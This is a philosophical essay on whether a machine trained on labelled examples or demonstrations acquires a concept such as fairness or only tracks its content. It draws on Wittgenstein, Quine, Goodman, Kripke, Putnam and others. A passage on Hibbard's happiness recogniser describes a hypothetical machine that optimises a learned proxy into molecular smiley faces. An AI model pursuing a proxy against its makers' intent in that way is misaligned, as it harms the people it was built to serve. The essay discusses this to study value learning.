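# Can a machine learn a concept from examples, or only its content? What this means for teaching values

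## What is the difference between having a concept and having only its content?

A concept, such as *cheese*, *year* or *fair*, is what a thinker uses to treat many different things as one kind. People learn many of their concepts from examples others show them, and engineers now train machines in a similar way. They collect cases, label each with the right answer, and adjust the machine until its answers match. The method works well for sorting photographs. Developers also want to use it to teach machines values, so an old philosophical question now has some practical importance. If a learner sorts cases as its teacher does, has it acquired the teacher's concept, or something less?

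Suppose a teacher writes a hundred short stories about people dividing things and labels each one fair or unfair. The unfair ones include a story in which two sisters rake a lawn together and the neighbour pays only the elder. The fair ones include a story in which three flatmates set the rent by the size of their rooms. A learner studies all hundred stories, then sorts twenty new, unlabelled ones as the teacher would have.

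The learner could give twenty correct answers and still lack much of the concept of unfairness. It may not know that an unfair division gives somebody grounds for complaint. It may not understand "unfair but legal", since no story used such a phrase. If the teacher mislabeled story 37, a person who has the concept would probably object, while this learner might change how it sorts stories to match the label.

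The *extension* of a concept is the set of all cases it applies to. The extension of *fair* includes every fair division that anyone has made or could make, and the hundred stories contain only a small part of it. *Content* is what is represented by a state, such as a belief, a perception or a pattern of activity inside a machine. *Concept possession* means being able to think with a concept by applying it, drawing inferences from it, combining it with other concepts and correcting mistakes in its use. Philosophers disagree about what a concept is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) gives three main candidates, which are a mental representation, an ability, and an abstract object that is roughly the meaning of a word. We don't need to settle the dispute here, because every side needs an account of what it takes for a thinker to have a concept.

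### Three readings of the question

One way to read the question is as a contrast between the cases a concept covers and what makes them count as cases. Logicians call these the concept's extent (or extension) and its intent. Otsuka (2024), in *What Machine Learning Tells Us About the Mathematical Structure of Concepts*, uses the concept *human* as an example. Its extent includes Socrates and Caesar, and its intent is the set of properties that define it, such as being rational and walking on two legs. Formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics, defines a concept as a pair (*I*, *E*), where *I* holds exactly the properties that all members of *E* share, and *E* holds exactly the things that have all the properties in *I*.

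Given the complete list of cases and their properties, each half determines the other. But a learner never has the complete list. If it takes a sample *S* from *E* and collects the properties that all members of *S* share, it gets everything in *I* and usually some extra properties. Both of the stories above are about money. If every fair story in the sample were too, the learner would include "is about money" in its definition and fail to classify a fair division of chores as fair.

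A different reading contrasts the content a state carries with the concept a thinker has. In *The nonconceptual content of experience*, Crane borrows an example from Dennis Stampe. A tree's 70 rings carry the information that it is 70 years old, but nobody supposes that the tree has the concept of a year, which a woman would need in order to *believe* that she is 70. Crane draws on this contrast to define nonconceptual content. A state has such content if something can be in that state without having the concepts that properly specify what the state represents.

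The tree is an extreme case, and some philosophers deny that information of this sort is content at all. Perception is a more serious case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* (2003), Gareth Evans introduced the notion of nonconceptual content into analytic philosophy in 1982. He argued that the information our senses deliver is nonconceptual, and becomes conscious only when it feeds into a system that reasons and applies concepts. Christopher Peacocke also argued that perception can be more fine-grained than our concepts, since a person can see the exact shade of red on a wall without having a concept of that shade.

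Peacocke at first argued that a creature with no concepts could not have such content. José Luis Bermúdez disagreed, because he wanted to explain the behaviour of creatures without language, and Peacocke later changed his mind. On Peacocke's earlier view, a machine with no concepts at all could not have even the content of *fair*.

On Crane's account, having a concept, rather than only its content, involves being able to make inferences with it. Someone who believes that cheese is nutritious must have other beliefs about cheese, at least that it is edible. Someone who believes that *a* is F, that *b* is F and that *a* is not *b* will be ready to conclude that at least two things are F, and the inference works because these beliefs share the concept F. Perceptions lack these inferential connections. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads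 at their ends, and they still look unequal after the viewer has measured them and come to believe they are equal. A learner with only the content of *fair* would be in a somewhat similar position, because it would respond correctly to each story but its response would not be connected to anything else. Crane allows that even a giant look-up table might underlie the inferences, so the way a machine is built does not rule out in advance that it has concepts.

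Philosophers disagree about whether the difference lies in the content or in the state that has it. Heck pointed out in 2000 that "nonconceptual" might mean that the content is of a different kind from a belief's, or only that a subject can be in the state without having the relevant concepts. Bermúdez and Toribio have both replied that these two claims are either both true or both false. The weaker claim, about states, seems to be enough for thinking about a learner. The learner's state and the teacher's belief could both represent a division as unfair, even though only the teacher's belief requires the concept of unfairness.

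The remaining reading distinguishes a concept that people share from one person's account of it. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin called the first a "concept" and the second a "conception". Two people who disagree about whether inheritance is fair are presumably arguing about the same concept. A teacher who thinks that reward should follow effort will label her stories accordingly, and her learner may learn her theory of fairness rather than the shared concept.

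For machines, the most useful of these contrasts is between carrying a content and possessing a concept. Here, a learner has "only the content" if its states track what a concept covers but it lacks the abilities that possessing the concept consists of. The most testable sign of possession is that the learner handles new cases correctly, though philosophers disagree about which other tests it must pass.

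The distinction between having a concept and having only its content is not standard wording. Many philosophers treat concepts as the parts that make up contents, so they would find it odd to oppose the two. *The Ontology of Concepts* (Margolis and Laurence, 2007) opens with Frege's complaint that the sense of the word "concept" is "sometimes psychological, sometimes logical, and sometimes perhaps a confused mixture of both". The closest phrase in writing on machine learning may be Boge's "functional concept proxies". *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) describes these as representations that play a concept's inferential role in certain contexts without capturing its meaning or its relations to other concepts.

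### How a machine learns from labelled cases and demonstrations

These systems are mostly artificial neural networks. A network consists of many small units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the sum, and passes the result to the next layer. Before training, the weights are more or less arbitrary, and so is the output.

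Suppose an engineer trains a network on the hundred stories, after turning the words into numbers. The network takes in one story and produces a prediction, say a probability of 0.3 that the label is "fair". The label is in fact "fair". A formula called the loss function turns the miss into a single number. A common choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right label, here −ln 0.3, or about 1.2. Calculus then supplies, for every weight *w*, the direction in which a small change would reduce the loss *L*, and the training program takes a small step of size η that way:

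*w* (new) = *w* (old) − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*

If the network's next attempt at the same story yields 0.6, the loss has fallen to about 0.5. The program runs through the stories many times until the loss stops falling. Then the engineer freezes the weights and tests the network on held-out cases, here the teacher's twenty extra stories, which played no part in the adjustment. This procedure is called supervised learning.

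According to Freiesleben, such training aims at the best possible predictor, which derives from the conditional probability of the label given the input. In the example, that is the probability that this teacher would write "fair" under this story. It may be an excellent guide to fairness, but it is a fact about the teacher's labelling. He adds in a footnote that the best predictor has definite values only for inputs that have some probability of appearing in the data. The training objective therefore doesn't define a right answer for a kind of story the teacher would never have written.

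Learning from demonstrations uses the same loop. A demonstration is a recorded example of the desired behaviour, such as a request to divide a bonus among five employees and a thoughtful manager's answer. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, first trains on a huge amount of text by predicting the next word or piece of a word. Fine-tuning continues this training on a smaller, chosen set of data, here the demonstrations. The model predicts the manager's answer piece by piece, and each error adjusts the weights. The word "fair" need not appear anywhere in the demonstrations. The value is implicit in what the manager did, and the model receives no direct signal about which features of the answer mattered.

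Beckmann and Queloz (2025) explain in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that a model will learn to tell the Golden Gate Bridge from the Brooklyn Bridge if doing so improves its predictions, and won't if it never does. So if every fair division in the demonstrations is also equal, separating *fair* from *equal* won't improve the model's predictions during fine-tuning. But the model may have already learned the difference during its first training on ordinary text, where people often argue about it. Freiesleben takes the success of fine-tuning on small amounts of data as evidence that networks bring general and reliable features to a new task. Unlike a learner who has seen only the hundred stories, a fine-tuned model can also use what it learned earlier.

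### Why it matters when the lesson is a value

Held-out cases usually come from the same source as the training cases, so they share that source's peculiarities. Freiesleben mentions a well-known example in which a network separates huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. Such a network would do well on held-out photographs with the same pattern of snow but fail on a husky in the snow. The engineers can then collect better photographs, and the mistake will have done little harm.

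The difference matters more for values, because the machine is supposed to act on what it has learned, often in situations that nobody labelled. The essay collection Read the Sequences quotes and criticises an early proposal to build simple machines that learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines as their emotional values. The first machine might sort photographs very well, but a machine that acts to bring about whatever the sorter classes as happiness will change which cases the sorter is given. It could produce faces and voices unlike any in the training set, and the sorter's agreement with its teacher on the old examples doesn't guarantee that they would agree on the new ones.

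A learner that can reason with the concept of fairness has some means of working out an unfamiliar case and of noticing that its first response was wrong. But having the concept doesn't guarantee that the learner will act fairly, since a swindler also has it and uses it to choose his victims.

### Is there a gap at all?

Some philosophers hold that a learner can sort every example correctly and still lack the concept. In *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism*, Brandom imagines a parrot trained to say "That's red" in front of red things. The parrot classifies reliably, but it does not treat "That's red" as ruling out "That's green" or as following from "That's scarlet", so Brandom concludes that it lacks the concept.

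Others treat the difference as a matter of degree. Beckmann and Queloz replace the yes-or-no question of whether language models understand with a hierarchy of kinds of understanding. Freiesleben gives the example of a child who can add positive numbers but not negative ones, and so has learned addition to some degree.

One could also hold that having a concept requires nothing beyond performance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on nonconceptual content notes, without endorsing this view, that if having the concept of an F requires only telling Fs from other things, or acting on them suitably, then evidence that a creature represents Fs is also evidence that it has the concept.

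In the case of the hundred stories, denying the gap between concept and content is less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose the learner sorts all twenty new stories correctly and then calls it fair when a nurse who worked double shifts gets the same bonus as everybody else. Someone who denies the gap would say that the learner had the concept *equal* all along, rather than the content of *fair* without the concept.

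## Why can examples alone not fix which concept is meant?

The learner that approved of the nurse's bonus had a concept that matched the teacher's on all hundred stories. Several concepts can fit the same examples equally well, so the examples alone can't show which one the teacher meant. Philosophers call this *underdetermination*. If the teacher added a story about a nurse, other concepts would still fit the longer list as well as hers. Four twentieth-century arguments explain why more examples don't remove the problem, and one of them casts doubt on whether even the teacher means anything definite.

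### Two nuts, a rabbit and an emerald

*Ostension* is teaching a word or concept by pointing to or showing an example. In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein (1953) imagines a teacher pointing to two nuts and saying "That is called 'two'". He calls this definition perfectly exact, but a pupil who doesn't know what sort of thing the teacher is naming may suppose that "two" is the name of this group of nuts. If the teacher wants to name the group, the pupil may make the opposite mistake and take the name for a numeral. The pupil might even take a person's name for a colour word or a point of the compass. Wittgenstein concludes that an ostensive definition "can be variously interpreted in every case".

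Examples of what a word doesn't cover have the same weakness. Someone could try to explain "modest" by pointing to an arrogant man and saying that he is not modest, but he presumably lacks many other qualities too.

The teacher might try "This number is called 'two'", but that only helps a pupil who already has the concept of a number. She must first explain "number" to any other pupil. Or perhaps the pupil only has to guess whether she is pointing to the shape, the colour or the number. Wittgenstein then asks what pointing to a colour consists in, and invites the reader to point to a piece of paper, then to its shape, then to its colour. Most people will say they meant or attended to something different each time. He grants that people often do certain things when they attend to a shape, such as following the outline with their eyes, but none of these happens every time. Even a hearer who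 had all the teacher's experiences as she pointed to a circle could go on to use the word "circle" differently.

Pointing can still teach a concept when the learner already knows the rest of what he needs. "This is the king" tells someone how to use a chess piece if he already knows the rules and only needs to learn what the king looks like.

Quine (1960), in *Word and Object*, describes a linguist studying a language that nobody has translated. Its speakers say "Gavagai" when a rabbit runs past, and they assent to "Gavagai?" on just the occasions when an English speaker would assent to "Rabbit?". The linguist naturally translates the word as "rabbit". But it could instead apply to brief stages in a rabbit's life or to undetached parts of rabbits. It could also name rabbithood, or the single scattered object made up of all rabbits. Further pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points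 to a rabbit also points to a stage of it, a part of it and a place where rabbithood is present.

So the linguist touches the rabbit's ear, then its foot, and asks "Is this the same gavagai as that?" A "yes" seems to rule out that "gavagai" means a rabbit part. But if the local expression he translates as "is the same as" really means "belongs to the same rabbit as", a speaker talking about parts would also say "yes". Quine argues that the linguist can always keep an odd translation of one word by adjusting his translation of the others.

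Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) shows how the same examples can fit two different concepts. A thing is *grue* if someone examined it before a time *t*, say midnight tonight, and it is green, or if nobody examined it before *t* and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", although the second implies that an emerald first examined tomorrow will be blue.

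Goodman argued that we can't reject *grue* just because its definition mentions a date and *green*'s doesn't. He introduced a second word, *bleen*, which covers blue things examined before *t* and green things otherwise. Someone who had grown up with *grue* and *bleen* would have to define *green* as "grue if examined before *t*, and otherwise bleen", so to them *green* would be the word that depends on a date. Philosophers had long known that the past doesn't guarantee the future. Goodman added that "the future will resemble the past" doesn't help until somebody says in which respects.

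Observing emeralds tomorrow will distinguish *green* from this version of *grue*, though not from one that switches at a later date. But no sighting of a rabbit will ever distinguish rabbits from rabbit stages.

### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) goes further. Kripke presented its argument as Wittgenstein's "as it struck Kripke", and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, the result is so much a joint product that some philosophers credit it to "Kripkenstein". Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, gives the problem briefly. Suppose a woman has only ever added numbers smaller than 57, and now meets 68 + 57. She answers 125. A "bizarre" sceptic asks how she knows that the answer isn't 5. Perhaps by "+" she has always meant *quus*:

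*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57
*x* quus *y* = 5, otherwise

All her past sums fit both functions. So far this is Goodman's puzzle with numbers, but the sceptic wants to know what fact about her makes it true that she meant plus, not how an onlooker could find out. He lets her search her whole mind and history for that fact.

Remembering a rule she learned at school, such as counting out two heaps and then counting them together, doesn't settle what she meant. Her past uses of "count" were finite too, and the word may have stood for something that also departs from ordinary counting at 57. Her disposition to answer 125 doesn't settle it either. Kripke argued that people's dispositions are finite, since some numbers are too long for anyone to add before dying, and that people are also disposed to make mistakes. If a man regularly forgets to carry, a theory that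 defines his meaning by his dispositions implies that he is correctly computing some other function, when he is plainly adding badly. What somebody *will* answer doesn't determine what he *ought* to answer. The sceptic concludes that there is no fact about what she meant, and that even a God who could see everything in her mind would not find one.

The objection about dispositions applies directly to trained machines. An engineer can read every weight in a network and calculate what it will output for any story, including the one about the nurse. But the weights don't determine whether that output is a mistake. To judge that, the engineer has to appeal to what the teacher meant by "fair", and the sceptic will then ask what fact about the teacher settles what was meant.

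Wittgenstein's pupil, Quine's linguist and the student of emeralds all have too little evidence to tell which concept is the right one. Kripke's sceptic supposes that we have all the evidence, and still finds no fact that settles which concept the speaker means. *Gavagai again* (Williams, 2008) notes that Quine also concluded that there is no fact about whether "rabbit" refers to rabbits, their temporal slices or their parts. But Quine argued only from what an outsider can observe, while Kripke's sceptic also considers the speaker's inner life.

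Philosophers have contested Quine's claim that the odd translations work equally well, and Williams lists Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor among those who offered counterexamples. Evans considered how speakers combine words. If "gavagai" means rabbit part, one would expect speakers to call a brown rabbit with a white foot a "white gavagai", because it has a white part, but presumably they don't. A defender of Quine can reply by reinterpreting "white" as well. Still, the example shows that a learner who hears words in combination has much more evidence about their meaning than one who hears only labels.

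### Counting the concepts that fit

We can also show the problem by counting, without using strange words. Suppose the fairness of a division depends on at most four yes-or-no features: whether the shares are equal, whether everyone agreed beforehand, whether everyone did the same amount of work, and whether money is being divided. There are 2^4 = 16 possible cases. If a concept is a way of sorting these cases into fair and unfair, there are 2^16 = 65,536 possible concepts, since each case can be either.

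The teacher now labels ten of the sixteen cases. Each label rules out half of the remaining concepts, which leaves 2^6 = 64, one for each way of labelling the other six cases. For any one of those six, 32 of the concepts classify it as fair and 32 as unfair. If she labels it too, 32 concepts remain, and they split 16 to 16 on each of the other five cases. After fifteen labels, two concepts remain, and they disagree about the sixteenth case, so the examples settle only the cases she has labelled.

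The count understates the learner's problem, because it treats concepts that sort all the cases alike as one concept. The right answer is "yes" on the same occasions for *rabbit* and *rabbit stage*, so a learner couldn't tell them apart even with a complete set of labels.

Suppose that each of the 64 concepts is equally likely to be the teacher's. A learner that studies her ten labels carefully will get three of the other six cases right on average. A learner that tosses a coin will do just as well, and so will one that finds the most plausible pattern and predicts the opposite. This is an informal version of the *no-free-lunch* result, which David Wolpert proved in a general form in 1996. Averaged over every possible concept, no learning method does better than any other on cases outside its training examples.

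Real learners do much better than a coin toss because they have an *inductive bias*, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one candidate to another that fits the examples equally well. One kind of bias is a small *hypothesis space*, the set of candidate concepts that the learner can consider. For example, a learner might consider only ten: "always fair", "always unfair", and, for each of the four features, "fair exactly when it is present" and "fair exactly when it is absent". Any two of these agree on at most eight of the sixteen cases, so they must disagree on at least two of any ten different labelled cases. At most one candidate can therefore fit all ten labels, whereas an unbiased learner would still have 64 concepts that fit.

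A learner needs some bias to learn anything from examples, but that bias may lead it to the wrong concept. Suppose the teacher counts a division as fair if the shares are equal *or* everyone agreed beforehand, and that none of her ten examples has unequal shares that everyone had agreed to. The biased learner will settle on "fair exactly when the shares are equal". It will then be wrong about four of the six remaining cases, and it can't detect the error from its examples.

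Yudkowsky, in *Magical Categories*, does the same calculation for images. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels (the same number as the concepts above, by coincidence), so there are 2^65,536 possible images, a number with 19,729 digits. There are 2^(2^65,536) ways to divide these into positive and negative examples. Without inductive bias, a learner would need to see every possible image labelled to find the right division. He concludes that learning from labelled examples is "almost entirely a matter of inductive bias".

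Yudkowsky was criticising Bill Hibbard's 2001 proposal to hard-wire a learned recogniser of happiness into more intelligent machines. He had objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard found this absurd, because people can easily tell a molecular smiley from a smile and a more capable machine could surely do so too. Yudkowsky replies that telling two pictures apart is easy, since a program need only check whether their pixels differ. The machine must also decide whether a new picture belongs with the positive examples, and the picture's pixels don't contain that information. If the positive examples are smiles and the negative ones are frowns, cats, a boat and a car, then a concept that includes molecular smileys and one that excludes them both fit the training set perfectly.

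The sums show only that the choice of concept must depend on something besides the examples, so a machine could still choose the right one. Perhaps a capable machine's bias would be close enough to a person's for it to choose correctly, but Hibbard's point about accuracy doesn't give a reason to think so.

### Where could the rest come from?

People do learn "two", "rabbit" and "plus", and they mostly agree on how to apply them to new cases. Whatever they add to the examples has to explain that agreement. What makes the shared way of applying the words *correct* is another question, and an answer to one may not answer the other. Yudkowsky separates the two questions in his smiley-face example, where the classification the machine will choose depends on how it generalises, but whether that classification is correct depends on what its makers want.

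In *Natural Kinds*, Quine (1969) traced Goodman's puzzle to what he called an "innate flair" for natural kinds. People find two green stones more alike than a green one and a blue one without being taught to. In a passage reproduced in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), Quine describes this sense of similarity as part of our animal endowment. He thought natural selection presumably produced it, so far as it fits the regularities of nature. It changes as a person grows up, and in science, theoretical standards of similarity gradually replace it.

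A shared sense of similarity is a good explanation of why people converge on the same concept. Two children who find the same things alike will, after seeing the same few rabbits, identify the same new animals as rabbits. This also suggests why a machine might generalize differently, since its sense of similarity comes from its design and training data.

Similarity explains correctness less well. If science can improve on our sense of what is alike, then that sense can be wrong, and something else must make it wrong. Natural selection doesn't obviously favor *green* over *grue* either. Until *t*, creatures that expected grue emeralds would behave exactly like creatures that expected green ones, and would survive just as often.

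David Lewis looked to the world for what examples leave open. He held that for any set of actual or possible things there is a property of belonging to that set, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural/Non-Natural Distinction* explains. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), he counted even "gerrymandered wholes" as things. *Grue* therefore picks out a property just as *green* does. To distinguish them, Lewis said that some properties are more *natural* than others. In *Naturalness*, Dorr and Hawthorne give the example of being negatively charged, which Lewis would call much more natural than being either negatively charged or part of a spoon.

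Many philosophers have drawn from this the theory that a word means the most natural thing that fits people's use of it. On this theory, "+" means plus even though every sum to date also fits quus. Brian Weatherson argues in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* that "meaning = use plus naturalness" is at best a fallible rule of thumb and was never Lewis's theory.

The view offers a standard of correctness outside the learner. It explains convergence only if learners also tend to find the natural properties, a conjecture some AI researchers call the natural abstraction hypothesis. It also poses a problem for teaching values. Being an equal division is probably more natural, by Lewis's standard, than being a fair one, which may depend on effort, need and earlier promises. If naturalness decided what "fair" means, the learner that approved of the nurse's bonus might be right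 and the teacher wrong. One could answer that fairness is natural at some higher level than physics, but would then have to explain what makes a property natural at that level.

The remaining reply appeals to shared practice. For Wittgenstein, a pupil can learn something from "This is the king" because he has already mastered a game, and people master games by training among others who play them. Goodman also relied on practice to solve his own puzzle. People have made many predictions with *green* and none with *grue*, so *green* is better "entrenched". Practice explains much of the agreement between people, because a community corrects a child who extends the examples oddly. But each correction is one more example, which the child could also interpret in more than one way. Correction works only on learners who already respond to it much as everyone else does, so this reply seems to need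 something like Quine's sense of similarity.

Kripke also used practice to explain correctness. In his "sceptical solution", he concedes that no fact about a person makes it true that she means plus, but proposes that other people are entitled to say she does when her sums agree with theirs often enough. An answer of 5 is then wrong because the community would reject it. Wright (1984) describes a similar position as a "thinner" notion of correctness, and holds that the community does no better than the lone speaker on objective meaning. The community's past sums are also finite. If everyone began to answer 5 tomorrow, their agreement could not show that they had all gone wrong. That is hard to accept about addition, and perhaps harder about fairness, where reformers have often claimed that nearly everyone around them was mistaken.

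David Pears thought that Kripke had given the paradox too large a role. In *Man as the Measure*, published in the London Review of Books, he argues that for Wittgenstein the paradox follows from the mistaken assumption that some all-powerful "mental paradigm" must fix and preserve a word's meaning. People who assume this become sceptics when they look for the paradigm and don't find it. If Pears is right, it was a mistake to search the woman's mind for an item that rules out *quus*, and it would be better to look at how she works with numbers, such as how she checks a sum, what she says when two methods give different totals, and whether she takes back an answer when someone shows her that she forgot to carry.

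## How do people learn a concept by being shown?

A child learning to add sees sums with their answers, but somebody also counts out buttons with her, points to the one she missed, and waits to see whether she can go on alone. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about which parts of this lesson explain how she learns. Some credit the child's ability to notice what the examples have in common. Others think more depends on the object being shown, the teacher's corrections, or the child's sense of what the teacher is trying to do.

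### Picking out what the samples share

In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, Locke begins with an infant whose ideas are all of particular people. She uses "nurse" and "mamma" as names for two individuals. Later she notices that many other things resemble them in shape and other qualities, and she forms an idea that fits them all, which she calls "man". She does this by taking her ideas of Peter, James, Mary and Jane, leaving out what is peculiar to each, and keeping what they share, so Locke insists that she makes nothing new. She gets from *man* to *animal* by dropping the human shape and keeping life, sense and spontaneous motion. Locke calls this abstraction.

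On this account, everything in the concept comes from the samples. The learner must be able to remember the samples, compare them, and attend to one feature while ignoring the rest. She will also keep any feature that her samples share by accident.

Peter Geach attacked this theory, which he called "abstractionism", in *Mental Acts* (1957). He argued that nobody acquires any concept in this way, and logical concepts are his clearest case. A child can look at a red cup and attend to its colour, but she can't see anything to single out as *not*. If the cup isn't on the table, she just sees a table. Some abstractionists had replied that we get such concepts from the feelings that go with the words, such as hesitation for "or". But a waiter who says that lunch comes with soup or salad isn't hesitating, and he means the same by "or" as a customer who can't decide.

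Numbers are also difficult for the theory. To learn "three", the child would have to look at three cups, three spoons and three dogs and discard everything but their number. Gottlob Frege had already pointed out that a pile of playing cards has no single number, since it can be both one pack and 52 cards. The child therefore can't find the number until she knows what to count. Geach added that children learn to recite the numerals before they use them to count objects, whereas an abstractionist should expect the opposite.

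Geach thought that abstractionism fails even for *red*. A piece of red glass is also coloured, but nothing makes it coloured except its being red, so a child couldn't get *red* by attending to one feature of the glass and *coloured* by attending to another. Michael Ayers, writing about Locke, describes a related criticism. Red things range from nearly orange to nearly mauve, and two at opposite ends may resemble each other less, even in colour, than each resembles something that isn't red. So it is hard to say what single feature all red things share.

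Laurence and Margolis (2012), in *Abstraction and the Origin of General Ideas*, defend a more limited role for abstraction. They ask what must already be in a learner's mind for her to get *white* from seeing a snowball. If she already represents the snowball as white, cold and round, *white* did not come from abstraction. If she represents it only as "this" and the next one as "that", she has no basis for grouping them. Perhaps she represents the particular whiteness of each snowball, without yet having a general idea of white. She must then find the two whitenesses similar. But any two things are similar in countless ways, so she would have to find them similar *in being white*, which requires the idea she is meant to be acquiring.

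Laurence and Margolis conclude, by inference to the best explanation, that some general representations are probably innate. In their account, abstraction computes broader qualities from an inborn range of very fine-grained ones. This seems a reasonable account of how someone gets from many shades to *white*, but it is less clear what fine-grained qualities a child could combine to get *not* or *fair*. Locke thought that people put together some complex ideas differently, so that what is covetousness to one man is not covetousness to another.

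### Training before explanation

In Locke's account, a child forms a concept mostly without help. Wittgenstein thought this account assumes too much of a beginner. He held that a definition by pointing helps only someone who already knows what sort of thing the teacher is naming.

Lecture notes from the University of Warwick, *Peters and Initiation/ Williams and the ‘courtesy’ of elders* (2016), show how much such a learner must already know. Suppose a teacher points to someone and says "This is N". The pupil has to realise that N is the person, not the shirt. To do so, he must already know that "N is taller than Sally" makes sense and that "N is made by Crew in China" doesn't. He lacks only the label, like someone learning a second language. Wittgenstein made the same criticism of Augustine, who described in his *Confessions* how he worked out his first words by watching adults. Augustine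 wrote as if the child had arrived in a foreign country and already had a language, "only not this one".

A first language must therefore begin with something simpler, which Wittgenstein called "ostensive teaching". The teacher points to an object, draws the child's attention to it and says a word, and the child learns to react in a certain way. Valeri (2025), in *Bring Me an Apple!*, notes that Wittgenstein's German word for this training, *Abrichtung*, is the ordinary word for training animals, and that *The Brown Book* mentions example, reward and punishment among its methods. A child trained to obey "Bring me an apple!" fetches an apple rather than a book, and brings it without eating it. Nobody has explained the order to her, and she couldn't have followed an explanation, since she can't yet ask what anything is called.

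The learner still has to bring a set of natural reactions, according to Simpson (2013) in *Wittgenstein & Stage-Setting*. Adults build on these by modelling the right response, encouraging the child and redirecting her until she reacts in ways that they find natural too. The examples let her practise, and the adults' responses introduce a difference between getting it right and getting it wrong.

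But Brandom's parrot has been trained too, and he denies that it has the concept of red. If training produces only reactions, how does a child come to make judgments, which can be correct or incorrect? Meredith Williams answered this in "The Significance of Learning in Wittgenstein's Later Philosophy" (1994). When a toddler says "apple", adults treat her as having asked for an apple or identified one. Williams held that the child makes judgments and requests "only by virtue of a courtesy extended to the learner" by people who have mastered the practice and who provide the background she can't yet provide herself.

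The Warwick notes call this position odd because it seems to imply that having an ability is just being treated as if one had it. They also raise the question of what makes a pupil able to respond to this treatment. Many people talk to their dogs as though the dogs understood every word, but the dogs don't learn to speak, so some of the difference must lie in the learner. Luntley's *Wittgenstein and the path of learning* also rejects the social reading that Williams and Simpson share, and defends an individualistic one. Valeri holds that training alone can't explain how people learn a practice, since two people with the same training may react differently to the same order. Her explanation also includes the nature of the individual and of the species, and a "feeling", refined by experience, for when to keep a rule and when to change it.

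I think a weaker version of Williams's claim survives these objections.

Adults who treat a toddler's noises as requests give her a reason to make the right noise next time. That could help her learn to speak, even if it doesn't by itself make her a speaker.

Simpson also sees a tension in the whole account. If learning a concept means coming to react as one's elders do, it is not obvious how anyone could later criticise them. He thinks this tension between habit and criticism is unavoidable and healthy. For a concept like *fair*, the account must allow for someone who learned the word from her parents and later tells them that they divided something unfairly.

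### Whatever is the same kind as this

Saul Kripke, in *Naming and Necessity* (1980), and Hilary Putnam, in "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975), gave examples a much larger role. Suppose a teacher shows a child a ring and says "This is gold". On their view, "gold" applies to whatever is the same substance as the samples, or as nearly all of them, since a few might be something else.

Locke had considered the same case and concluded the opposite. He knew that a gold ring has some inner constitution that produces its colour, weight and tendency to melt. But nobody in his day knew what this constitution was, so he thought people must sort things by the qualities they can observe. Kripke and Putnam replied that the inner constitution can settle what the word applies to even if nobody knows what that constitution is. A child who calls a lump of pyrite "gold" because it glitters is mistaken, since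 pyrite has a different inner constitution from the sample she learned the word from.

Putnam imagined a planet called Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, which he called XYZ. In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. Putnam argued that "water" nevertheless referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth. He also said he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because other people in his community could.

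The learner with the hundred stories could sort new cases but might lack the concept. Putnam was in almost the reverse position with elms. He couldn't sort the trees, but he could think about elms, wonder how long they live, and accept a botanist's correction. On this account, a learner needs only some contact with the samples, or with people who have had it, and an intention to use the word for the same kind of thing.

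But the ring belongs to more than one kind, since it is gold, metal and jewellery. If the teacher meant metal, silver is the same kind of thing as the sample. Philosophers call this the *qua* problem, from the Latin for "as", because the teacher could be naming the sample *as* gold, *as* metal or *as* jewellery. Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny conclude in *Language and Reality* (1987) that whoever introduces the word must also think of the sample under some general description, such as "substance". On this view, the learner needs a concept like *substance* before she can learn *gold*, much as Wittgenstein's pupil needed *number* before he could learn "two".

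Sometimes the samples don't share a hidden kind. Putnam mentioned jade, a word people use for two different minerals. Fair divisions may not have anything like a chemical composition for experts to discover either, so "whatever is the same kind as these" may not help a learner much with *fair*.

### Two creatures and one object

Donald Davidson asked what makes a learner's response a response to one thing rather than another. We say that a dog that salivates when a bell rings is responding to the bell. But the vibration of the air near its ears and the activity in its nerves also come before the salivation every time. In "The Second Person" (1992), Davidson argued that we choose the bell because *we* find its rings alike, and that nothing in the dog's behaviour, taken alone, favours this choice.

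He described a child learning "table" in a similar way. The child and the adult both respond to tables, and the adult also notices the child's responses. One line runs from the child to the table, another from the adult to the table, and a third between the child and the adult. The child is responding to whatever lies where the first two lines meet. Davidson called this *triangulation*. Clavel Vázquez (2017), in *C. Engelland, Ostension*, summarises the learner's part as connecting the intention behind the other person's behaviour with changes in their surroundings.

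The second person also introduces the idea of a mistake. Suppose a solitary creature reacts to foxes just as it reacts to dogs. It may be mistaking foxes for dogs, or it may have one category that includes both. If a child says "dog" when she sees a fox and her mother says "no", they disagree where they usually agree, and the child can learn that what a thing is can differ from what she thinks it is. Davidson thought that nobody can have beliefs without some grasp of this difference. So the child must already react to things roughly as her teacher does, and must pay attention to the teacher's reactions as well as to the object. The example provides a cause of their reactions that both can perceive.

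Triangulation helps explain why "table" is about a table rather than about something in the child's eye or ear. It doesn't help Quine's linguist tell rabbits from rabbit stages. The disagreement about the fox shows only that mother and child differ, and something else has to make the child the one who is wrong. Davidson accepted that triangulation is necessary but not sufficient for thought, which he held also requires language. This leaves him with little to say about how a child gets her first concept before she has a language.

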